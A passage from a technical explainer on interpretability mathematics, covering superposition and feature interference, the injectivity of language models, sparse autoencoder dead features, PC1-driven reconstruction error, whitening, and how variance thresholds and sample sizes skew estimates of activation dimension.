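aᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The sum is interference from the other features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31. When two neighbors are both active at strength 1, reading either one gives 1.31.

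A linear probe can recover a feature even if its direction overlaps with those of other features. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) explain in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that a feature's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions can overlap. In r dimensions, linear probes can remove all the interference among up to r linearly independent features, but not among more than r features. This is because the table of every probe's response to every feature has rank at most r, and recovering m features perfectly would require rank m.

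If the directions are random, the typical overlap between two of them is 1/√r. That is 0.0156 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.0202 in 2,458, or 60% as many. With 50 features active at strength 1, the typical interference on an inactive feature rises from 0.11 to 0.14. Losing 40% of the dimensions thus adds only about 29% to the interference. If activations really filled just ten dimensions, three active features would be enough to produce typical interference of 0.55, which is hard to tell from a real signal. (An effective rank of 60%, such as Wang and colleagues found for attention outputs, doesn't mean that activations fit exactly into 60% of the dimensions, so these figures are only a guide.)

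### How sparse the features must be

Interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. Mathematicians have worked out how many dimensions are enough to recover m features when at most k are active:

| Recovery method | Inputs covered | Dimensions needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Every combination of k features | k log(m/k) |
| Linear | Every combination of k features | k² log m |
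| Linear | Typical combinations | k log m |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. One nonlinear method is to find the strongest feature, subtract its contribution and repeat. Garg and colleagues proved the linear result and showed that no linear method can do much better in the worst case, when the active features interfere in the same direction.

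Such coincidences are rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random feature directions and a fixed set of active features with strengths between −1 and 1. Without noise, every readout is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

r ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

With ε = 0.5, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 separates active features of strength 1 from inactive ones. For a 99% chance of success, the formula guarantees room for these numbers of features:

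| Features active at once | 2,458 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.1 million | 395 billion |
| 20 | 23,000 | 656 million |

Low dimension alone doesn't determine how many features a model can have. Increasing the number of features active at once from 16 to 20 reduces the guaranteed number of features by a factor of about 47 in 2,458 dimensions and about 600 in 4,096. The guarantee is conservative, but it assumes that feature directions are spread evenly over the space. Features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions because they often occur together, and a linear probe could then be less reliable on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

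Knowing that features are sparse does not always identify them either. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of colors in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 1). The activation (1, 1) could represent purple as one feature, or red and blue as two. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that a dictionary is identifiable if certain conditions hold, including that the data contain every combination of features. Any other dictionary that is equally efficient in the trade-off between dictionary size and the number of features per input must sometimes use at least twice as many features. But if two features always occur together in the same proportion, no analysis of activations can separate them, even with thousands of spare dimensions.

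### Different prompts, different activations

If "information" just means being able to tell inputs apart, language models lose almost none. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability 1 over the model's random starting weights.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. The parts of a standard transformer are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the activations identical.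 A finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't change this, because the steps cannot compress a region with volume into a set with none. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with identical activations. The closest two activations in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.129 apart. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from the activations at every position by trying candidate tokens one at a time until the model reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 exactly, taking 28 seconds each on average.

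Real computers don't satisfy the proof's assumption of unlimited precision. A 4,096-dimensional activation in bfloat16 has 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some of those prompts must produce the same activation. Such collisions seem rare in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a small number with 4-bit activations.

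### Recovering the input is not understanding the computation

The injectivity result implies little about effective dimension, because even one dimension can keep a finite set of prompts apart. Two activations have the same position along a line only if the line is perpendicular to the difference between them. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and each rules out only such lines, so almost any line gives each prompt its own position. Some positions would be extremely close together, but with unlimited precision they would still be different.

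Projecting a model's activations onto fewer dimensions can preserve the differences between prompts without preserving the model's predictions. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) projected middle-layer activations onto 128 directions chosen for their influence on the loss. Distances between similar prompts shrank to roughly √(128/d) of their original size, where d is the number of activation dimensions. For Mistral 7B this is about 18%, so the prompts remained distinguishable. But when Mistral 7B and two larger models continued from the projected activations, their predictions differed from the originals by 5 to 10 nats.

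Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails, the information isn't missing. This is true of information about the prompt, but researchers usually have the prompt already and want to know what the model has computed from it. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but a model that stores 8,633 hasn't necessarily factored it. The proof also applies to an untrained model with random weights, and SipIt works without any account of what the directions mean.

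Using features is also harder than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a layer can preserve many yes-or-no features without computing whether any two of them are both present. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of such tasks, computing m outputs takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Storing m features, with a fixed number active at once, takes a number of dimensions that grows only with log m.

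### Interference between weights

Even if we find the right features, superposition can make the connections between them misleading. The direct connection from a feature to an output is the dot product of the direction the feature writes to and the direction the output reads from. In a crowded space, unrelated features and outputs also have nonzero dot products. Researchers at Anthropic call these connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

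In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network twice to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The weights the task required were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, the required and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights was not enough to separate them.

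Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens all pass through those 256 dimensions, so their strengths depend on only about 2 million independent numbers. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this connection, and its effect on predictions is about a thousandth that of the most influential connections from "IN".

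Turner and colleagues therefore ranked connections by their effect on predictions instead of their size. The model has about 331 million connections, including those through attention and the feed-forward block. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But about half of the connections in a random sample were at least slightly helpful. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require an estimated 2.4% of all connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that describing the model with different features would leave fewer connections to interpret.

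## How variance affects what sparse autoencoders learn

A probe can recover information from a direction along which activations hardly vary if researchers know which property to look for. To find features they haven't named in advance, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but an SAE's training loss barely changes if it leaves out such a direction.

### The training loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the matching dictionary directions:

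x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant vector. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss in a form that covers most designs:

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

S is a penalty that keeps the strengths sparse. In a TopK SAE, S is zero because the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

An error of a given length adds the same amount to this loss whatever its direction. But the largest error an SAE can make by ignoring a direction depends on how far activations spread along it. Let fᵢ be the fraction of the variance along the i-th principal component that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The components are perpendicular, so their squared errors add up:

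average squared error = f₁λ₁ + f₂λ₂ + … + f_dλ_d

The SAE's loss therefore weights the unexplained share of each direction by that direction's variance. In the earlier example, the wide direction has variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001, and the narrow one has variance 0.5 and sensitivity 1. Cutting the unexplained share of the wide direction from 2% to 1% lowers the SAE's loss by 1, while reconstructing the narrow direction perfectly instead of not at all lowers it by only 0.5. But the first change lowers the language model's loss by 0.0005 nats, and the second lowers it by 0.25 nats.

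An SAE with unlimited active features could reconstruct both directions. When only 50 or 64 can be active at a time, reconstructing some directions better means reconstructing others worse, and the training loss doesn't account for sensitivity. Rare features are also at a disadvantage, because learning them barely lowers the average loss, however strong they are when they occur.

### Dead features and effective rank

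Many dictionary features are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating over 10 million tokens. In Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they found the most dead features in the attention outputs of every layer and the feed-forward outputs of the last two layers, where the effective rank was lowest.

They also trained their own SAEs on three layers of the same model. These are the results with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time:

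| Layer | Attention outputs: effective rank | Dead features | Residual stream: effective rank | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

The attention outputs had more dead features than the residual stream at the same layer in all nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. Effective rank doesn't fully explain how many features are dead. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, but when only 32 features could be active at a time, 46% were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. Wider dictionaries usually had a larger share of dead features, and allowing more features to be active at a time usually reduced that share.

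Wang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between features' random starting directions and the directions in which activations vary. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 43% of its length inside any given 768 of them. If most of the variance is in those 768, a new feature points mostly into dimensions where there is little to reconstruct. In a TopK SAE, a feature outside the k strongest also gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a feature that falls out of the top k early in training may never recover.

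### Starting features inside the top components

Their remedy, which they call Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting point:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract the mean.
2. Compute the principal components and keep the top ones (768 out of 4,096 in most of their experiments).
3. Give every dictionary entry a random direction, as usual, and project it onto the components kept.
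4. Copy these directions into the encoder, so that each feature initially responds to the same direction it writes.

Training then proceeds normally, and the features are free to move out of the subspace.

On the attention outputs of Llama's layer 15, with 32,768 features and 50 active, this cut the average number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. The 16,000 additional live features reduced the reconstruction error only slightly, from 33.4% of the variance to 31.7%. An extra loss term designed to revive dead features left 55 dead and an error of 32.2%. Any subspace size from 256 to 2,048 components worked reasonably well, but a random subspace made the SAE worse on every measure, so the benefit came from choosing high-variance directions rather than from using fewer directions.

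In a dictionary of about one million features, the initialization alone left many features dead. Wang and colleagues attribute these to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts weights using a running average of past gradients. If a feature has been inactive for a long time, this average is out of date and can cause an overly large update when the feature next activates. SparseAdam, a variant, updates a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active. The initialization and SparseAdam together reduced dead features from 87% to under 1%, so this reduction doesn't measure the effect of low rank by itself.

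The method hardly helped on the residual stream at layer 15, which was already close to full rank. It also did little when training began with many active features and gradually reduced the number, apparently because the features drifted out of the subspace early in training. In that case, Wang and colleagues suggest training on PCA-reduced activations until the SAE is sparse enough, then returning to the full space.

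### Features outside the subspace

Starting every feature inside 768 directions might make an SAE worse at representing the other directions. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured reconstruction error in the low-variance directions, which they call the dead subspace, for SAEs with and without the new initialization. The error was almost the same, at 0.00334 with the initialization and 0.00350 without. No live feature in either SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.15 or more with the dead subspace, so less than about 2% of each live feature's squared length lay inside it.

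They also checked whether the additional features were harder to interpret. In a blind test, they rated how consistent each feature's activating examples were, from 1 to 5. Across 50 features from each SAE, the average was 3.54 with the initialization and 3.52 without.

The initialization therefore seems to do no harm, but mainly because an ordinary SAE represents the low-variance directions no better. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of learned features there. The features may be too weak for the SAE to learn, or those directions may contain only small parts of features that lie mostly elsewhere. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because an SAE trained on squared error would probably miss weak features even if the model depended on them. The lack of learned features in low-variance directions is therefore poor evidence that the model has no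 features there.

Wang and colleagues say that the causal link between low rank and dead features is also unresolved, and they suggest optimization dynamics and competition between features as possible explanations. Changing the starting directions changed the number of dead features, which shows that initialization matters but not why low-rank activations make a random start so much worse.

### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

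Variance also affects how researchers judge a trained SAE. The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. Delisle and Tan split FVU into the error along the first principal component (PC1) and the error in the remaining directions, which they call content.

Let w be PC1's share of the total variance T. Then PC1 has variance wT and the content has (1 − w)T. If the SAE fails to explain a fraction FVU_PC1 of the former and FVU_content of the latter, its total squared error is wT × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w)T × FVU_content. Dividing by T gives

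FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_content

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

When massive activations give PC1 nearly all the variance, 1 − w is tiny and the total says little about the content. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of several models, with 64 active features, and measured both errors on new text:

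| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total unexplained | Content unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Judged by total variance, the Qwen dictionary is the best in the table, since it explains 99.96%. Judged by content, it is the worst.

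The total FVU can also change when the dictionary stays the same. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. Its total FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token passages to 11.9% on 2,049-token passages, because PC1 accounts for a smaller share of the variance in longer passages. Its content FVU fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

The content isn't confined to a few directions either. In GPT-2, the 64 principal components after PC1 left 54% of the content variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 36%. The SAE also uses 64 features per token, but it draws them from a larger dictionary and left only 14% unexplained.

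Leaving out PC1 corrects for one dominant direction, but content FVU is still a variance-weighted average over the others. If a thousand small directions together held 1% of the content variance, an SAE could miss all of them and its content FVU would rise by at most one percentage point.

### Why different runs rebuild PC1 differently

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if another run contains one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. By this standard, runs on GPT-2 shared 47% of their features.

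In GPT-2, the most important features were less likely to recur across runs than features chosen at random, contrary to what one would expect. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss rose. About 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

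PC1 itself hardly differs between runs, but an SAE can rebuild it in infinitely many ways. Let v be PC1's direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, and consider two features at an angle θ on either side of v:

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

Their sum is 2 cos θ v, so giving each a strength of a/(2 cos θ) exactly rebuilds a PC1 component of size a. With θ = 60° and a = 100, each feature has strength 100 and contributes 50 along PC1, while their contributions of +86.6 and −86.6 along u cancel. Another run might use a different direction perpendicular to PC1 in place of u. Its features would also rebuild PC1 exactly, but their cosine similarity with the features from this run could be only 0.25.

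This also explains why such features look important. Deleting one of the two removes 50 from the reconstruction along PC1 and adds a spurious 86.6 along u. The squared error is 10,000, the same as from deleting both. At θ = 80°, deleting one feature causes more than eight times the squared error of deleting both. The high importance score then reflects how the SAE reconstructed PC1, and the language model may not use u.

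Delisle and Tan call partially aligned features like these tiles. They found 38 to 106 per dictionary, about 1% of the live features, and almost none recurred across runs. To test whether the damage came from broken cancellation, they deleted only the part of each important feature perpendicular to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This reproduced 97.5% of the damage from deleting the features entirely in GPT-2. It reproduced 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, so losing PC1 itself mattered more there.

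The result depends partly on how researchers measure importance. Excluding each passage's first position from the importance calculation raised sharing among GPT-2's top 50 features from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This would be expected if that position has nearly all the massive activations. Measuring importance by replacing a feature's nonzero strengths with other values from its usual range, instead of with zero, gave 83% sharing in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

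TopK training allows this arrangement because it limits how many features are active, but not how strong they are. The pair above needs a total strength of a/cos θ, whereas a single feature pointing along PC1 needs only a. A small penalty on the sum of the strengths should therefore favor features closer to PC1. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% without reducing reconstruction quality. But the number of partially aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, rather than the SAE switching to a single aligned feature, and most of them now recurred in other runs. The penalty seems to have led different runs to mix PC1 with other directions in the same way.

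### Taking PC1 out before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the mean and the PC1 component from every activation and train the SAE on what remains. They add both back when the SAE's output goes back into the language model, which preserves the signal that attention sinks depend on.

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, PC1 removed | Content unexplained, standard | Content unexplained, PC1 removed |
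|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Removing PC1 made the important features much more reproducible wherever they had been unstable. Content error improved only slightly, except in Qwen, where it fell by a third. Qwen probably improved more because removing PC1 freed far more capacity on ordinary tokens, where about 27 of its 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with about 3 in GPT-2. On tokens with massive activations, the number was about 63 in both models.

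In Qwen, replacing the middle-layer activations with the standard SAE's reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 0.115 nats. Removing PC1 before training the SAE reduced this increase to 0.065 nats. However, the modified SAE has the advantage of carrying the PC1 value as a 65th number. When Delisle and Tan cut it to 63 features plus PC1, it kept 99% of its improvement in content error in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models.

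They also tested whether the new rankings led to features that control behavior. They picked five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from one sentence to another to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With standard SAEs, the switch never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After PC1 removal, it worked in 7%, 37.5% and 2% of cases, respectively. Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking, without retraining, worked about as well. The ranking was therefore a bigger obstacle to finding useful features than the dictionary was.

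Other tests improved less. Accuracy on four text classification tasks, using 20 features at a time, changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. When another language model wrote descriptions of the top features, the descriptions predicted the features' activations better in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Across whole dictionaries, runs still shared only 44 to 68% of their features. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important features were so unstable, but not why SAEs differ between runs in general.

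### Where the problem is small

The Gemma models hardly needed the correction, since their most important features already recurred. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B didn't need it either, since PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance there and 96% of the top 50 features were shared without the correction.

Many published dictionaries also avoid most of the hidden error. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, content FVU was typically 2 to 5% higher than total FVU, although it was 56% higher in one middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. But in Gemma Scope 2, a newer set, content FVU was about twice total FVU.

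How the activations were prepared explains much of this. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every token's vector to the same length before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU on the rescaled activations but 10.9 times on the original ones. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded extremely long vectors from its training data. Its content FVU was typically about 99 times total FVU when measured on all tokens. Without the longest 0.8% of vectors, the ratio was about 1.03 in the early and middle layers.

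A dictionary trained without those tokens fails on them. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the extreme tokens. These SAEs did slightly better than standard ones on ordinary tokens, but when their reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations on all tokens, GPT-2's loss was 5.32 instead of 4.11.

### Whitening

Whitening goes further than removing PC1, because it equalizes the variances of all the components. If an SAE trains on whitened activations and computes its error there too, the loss becomes

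average squared error = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_d

and a direction's original variance no longer matters.

In the best-known test of whitening, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whiten the encoder's input but convert the output back before computing the reconstruction error. The original variances therefore still weight that error. Their whitening changes the scale of the inputs the encoder reads and of the feature strengths that any sparsity penalty applies to.

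They argue that whitening makes it easier for training to find the right features. In a simulation with two overlapping features in two dimensions, the sparsest dictionary was not the true one before whitening, and afterwards it was. They then trained SAEs of two designs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, and compared them on a standard benchmark:

| Measure | ReLU SAE | ReLU, whitened | TopK SAE | TopK, whitened |
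|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one-feature probes | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Effect on the target class alone | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

When probes classified text using a single SAE feature, whitening improved their accuracy by more than five points for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Whitening also greatly improved the ReLU SAEs' scores on two tests of whether deleting features has a specific effect, but not those of the TopK SAEs, which had started higher. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs on both tests.

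Whitening more than doubled the gap between the score for preserving predictions and a perfect score of 1 for ReLU SAEs, and more than tripled it for TopK SAEs, though Sarawatula and Klindt describe the losses in reconstruction as modest. They suggest that whitened SAEs may use some of their capacity on directions that contain only noise.

The probes probably improved because the remaining components were rescaled, not because PC1 was removed. Delisle and Tan also tried one-feature probes on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and removing PC1 did not improve the probes' average accuracy in either model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the layers and tasks were different.

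Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations, with the same budget of 64 numbers per token for each method:

| Model | Total unexplained: standard | PC1 removed | Whitened | Content unexplained: standard | PC1 removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.49% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.040% | 0.025% | 0.096% | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% |
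| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% |

Whitening increased the total error in every model, by a factor of 2.4 in Qwen. But it reduced Qwen's content error by 39%, about as much as removing PC1 did, and Qwen predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstructions than with the standard SAE's. GPT-2's predictions were slightly worse with the whitened SAE, with a loss of 4.136 compared with 4.114 for the standard one.

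The Qwen result is weaker evidence about equal weighting than it seems. To avoid magnifying noise, Delisle and Tan divided each component by √(λᵢ + ε), where ε is a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. PC1's variance is so large in Qwen that ε is about 300 times the average variance of the other components. Whitening therefore shrank PC1 a great deal but divided nearly all the other components by almost the same number, leaving their relative variances almost unchanged. This may be why the two methods gave such similar results. In Gemma-2-2B, the average component has a variance close to ε, so whitening evened out the components other than PC1 more. Content error rose slightly there, which is unsurprising because content FVU still gives the most weight to the largest components outside PC1.

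### The error that remains

Even with PC1 removed, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 11 to 28% of the content variance unexplained. Two years earlier, Engels and colleagues had studied this kind of unexplained variance, which they called dark matter (different from Cancedda's dark band of the unembedding). They used only tokens after position 200, so massive activations at the start of a text had little influence on their results.

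They examined published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a linear map B that predicted the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

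An SAE that misses a whole direction u leaves the error (u·x)u, which a linear map of the activation x can reproduce exactly. From such linear error, Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. Squared error would make SAEs most likely to miss subspaces with small variance, but the researchers did not test this because they did not sort the error by variance. They did rule out a simpler explanation, that SAE reconstructions are just too short. If that were the cause, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

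In the middle layers studied, widening the dictionary while keeping the same number of active features reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error, the part that B couldn't predict, roughly constant. If the trend continues, even an enormous dictionary would leave some variance unexplained. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as the dictionary widened.

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. They conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. Restoring either part to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear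 part isn't harmless noise.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower but more accurate way of choosing the active features lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor feature selection by the encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. Reconstructions from SAEs on earlier parts of the network predicted 4 to 14% of it.

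*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that part of the linear error consists of features the dictionary was too small to include. The paper compared Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on general text, with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. A dictionary that covers one subject can presumably include directions that have too little variance in general text for a general dictionary to learn.

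*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that published figures for dark matter aren't interchangeable because they measure different things, and that the origin of the constant error is unresolved. It also reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score doesn't establish that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

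## How the choice of a variance threshold changes the conclusion

Training an SAE on squared error gives small-variance directions little weight, but a variance threshold ignores them entirely because it drops every component after the running total of variance reaches a chosen percentage. The number of components it keeps depends on that percentage and on earlier choices about which texts, tokens and layer to use, whether to subtract the mean, and how many activations to collect. Some of these choices can change the count for the same model by a factor of ten or more.

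### The percentage

In the earlier example of 100 directions, one has variance 900 and the others have variance 1. A 90% threshold keeps one component, a 91% threshold keeps 11, and a 95% threshold keeps 51. The count starts rising just above 90% only because the first component holds 90.1% of the variance.

A smoother spectrum has no natural cutoff. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) generated synthetic 512-dimensional activations in which the variance of the i-th component was proportional to 1/i^1.5, to resemble the late layers of trained networks. The top 34 components held 90% of the variance. The table compares this spectrum with the 100-direction example and Salfati's approximate figures for GPT-2.

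| Variance kept | 100 directions | Synthetic, 512 dimensions | GPT-2, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 34 | 2 |
| 95% | 51 | 87 | 8 |
| 99% | 91 | 310 | 64 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 484 | 256 |

GPT-2's activations seem to occupy 0.3% of the available directions if the threshold is 90% of the variance, and a third of them if it is 99.9%. Even the 99.9% threshold discards directions that matter to the model, since applying it tripled GPT-2's perplexity.

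### Outliers and the mean

Removing the direction with variance 900 and leaving the other 99 unchanged reduces the total variance from 999 to 99. Reaching 90% of that total, or 89.1, takes 90 components instead of one, so the apparent dimension of the activations rises by 89 even though they have lost a direction.

Leaving out outlier tokens can change how many components a variance threshold keeps in a real model. In Delisle and Tan's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, a 90% threshold keeps one component when all tokens are included. It keeps at least 30 when the first position is excluded, because PC1's share of the variance drops to about 3% and no later component can have a larger share. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 stays dominant without the first position, so the threshold keeps one component either way.

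The five-standard-deviation rule that Wang and colleagues used to exclude outliers works only if outliers are rare enough, because outliers also inflate the standard deviation. If a fraction q of the tokens is extreme, their norms can be at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the mean, however long the vectors are. This limit is 11.3 if one token in 128 is extreme, but only 4.4 if one in 20 is, so the rule would never exclude the extreme tokens in a set of 20-token prompts with one extreme token each.

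Forgetting to subtract the mean can also create a dominant direction. Suppose 99 directions have variance 1, and every token has the value 30 along the 100th. The mean squared value along that direction is 900, so PCA on the raw activations gives the same spectrum as in the original example. The 90% threshold again keeps one component, but now all tokens have the same value along it. Subtracting the mean first raises the count to 90.

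### Texts and layers

The choice of inputs can change which model appears to have the highest dimension. Raju measured participation ratios for 36 families of image models on six datasets. The DINOv2 family averaged 228 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals, which was the highest of any family. On satellite images it averaged 16 and ranked 26th.

The number of components kept varies just as much between layers. In Pythia-160M, a 90% threshold keeps one component after layer 3 but about 18 or more at the embedding, where the first principal component explains little of the variance.

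Even the trend across layers can reverse. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the participation ratio in a Llama 3 model rose towards the middle layers and then fell, the opposite of a compression valley. This is probably because they used only the last token of each sentence, while Llama's massive activations are mostly at the first token.

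### The number of samples

Suppose researchers record one activation from a 4,096-dimensional residual stream for each of 200 prompts. After they subtract the mean, the 200 vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 199 directions. All the variance must therefore lie in a subspace with less than 5% of the stream's dimensions.

The participation ratio is too low in small samples as well. Its denominator, Σλᵢ², equals the average squared dot product over all pairs of centered activations, including pairs that match an activation with itself. With n activations, one pair in n is a self-pair. If every activation has squared length T, each self-pair contributes T², while the other pairs average T² divided by the true participation ratio. Therefore

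1/PR_measured ≈ 1/n + 1/PR_true

Chun and colleagues derive this formula with a third term for the number of neurons, which matters for brain recordings that capture only some of them. Researchers can record every coordinate of a language model, so the term drops out here. The formula gives these measured values:

| Activations | True value 50 | True value 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 44 |
| 200 | 40 | 143 |
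| 10,000 | 50 | 476 |

With 48 activations, a tenfold difference looks less than twofold. Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by averaging only over activations from different samples. They tested the correction on the Llama model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, though it kept the overall trend across layers. The corrected estimate hardly changed with sample size. The simple formula assumes that activations have similar lengths, so it would be inaccurate for a sample with massive activations.

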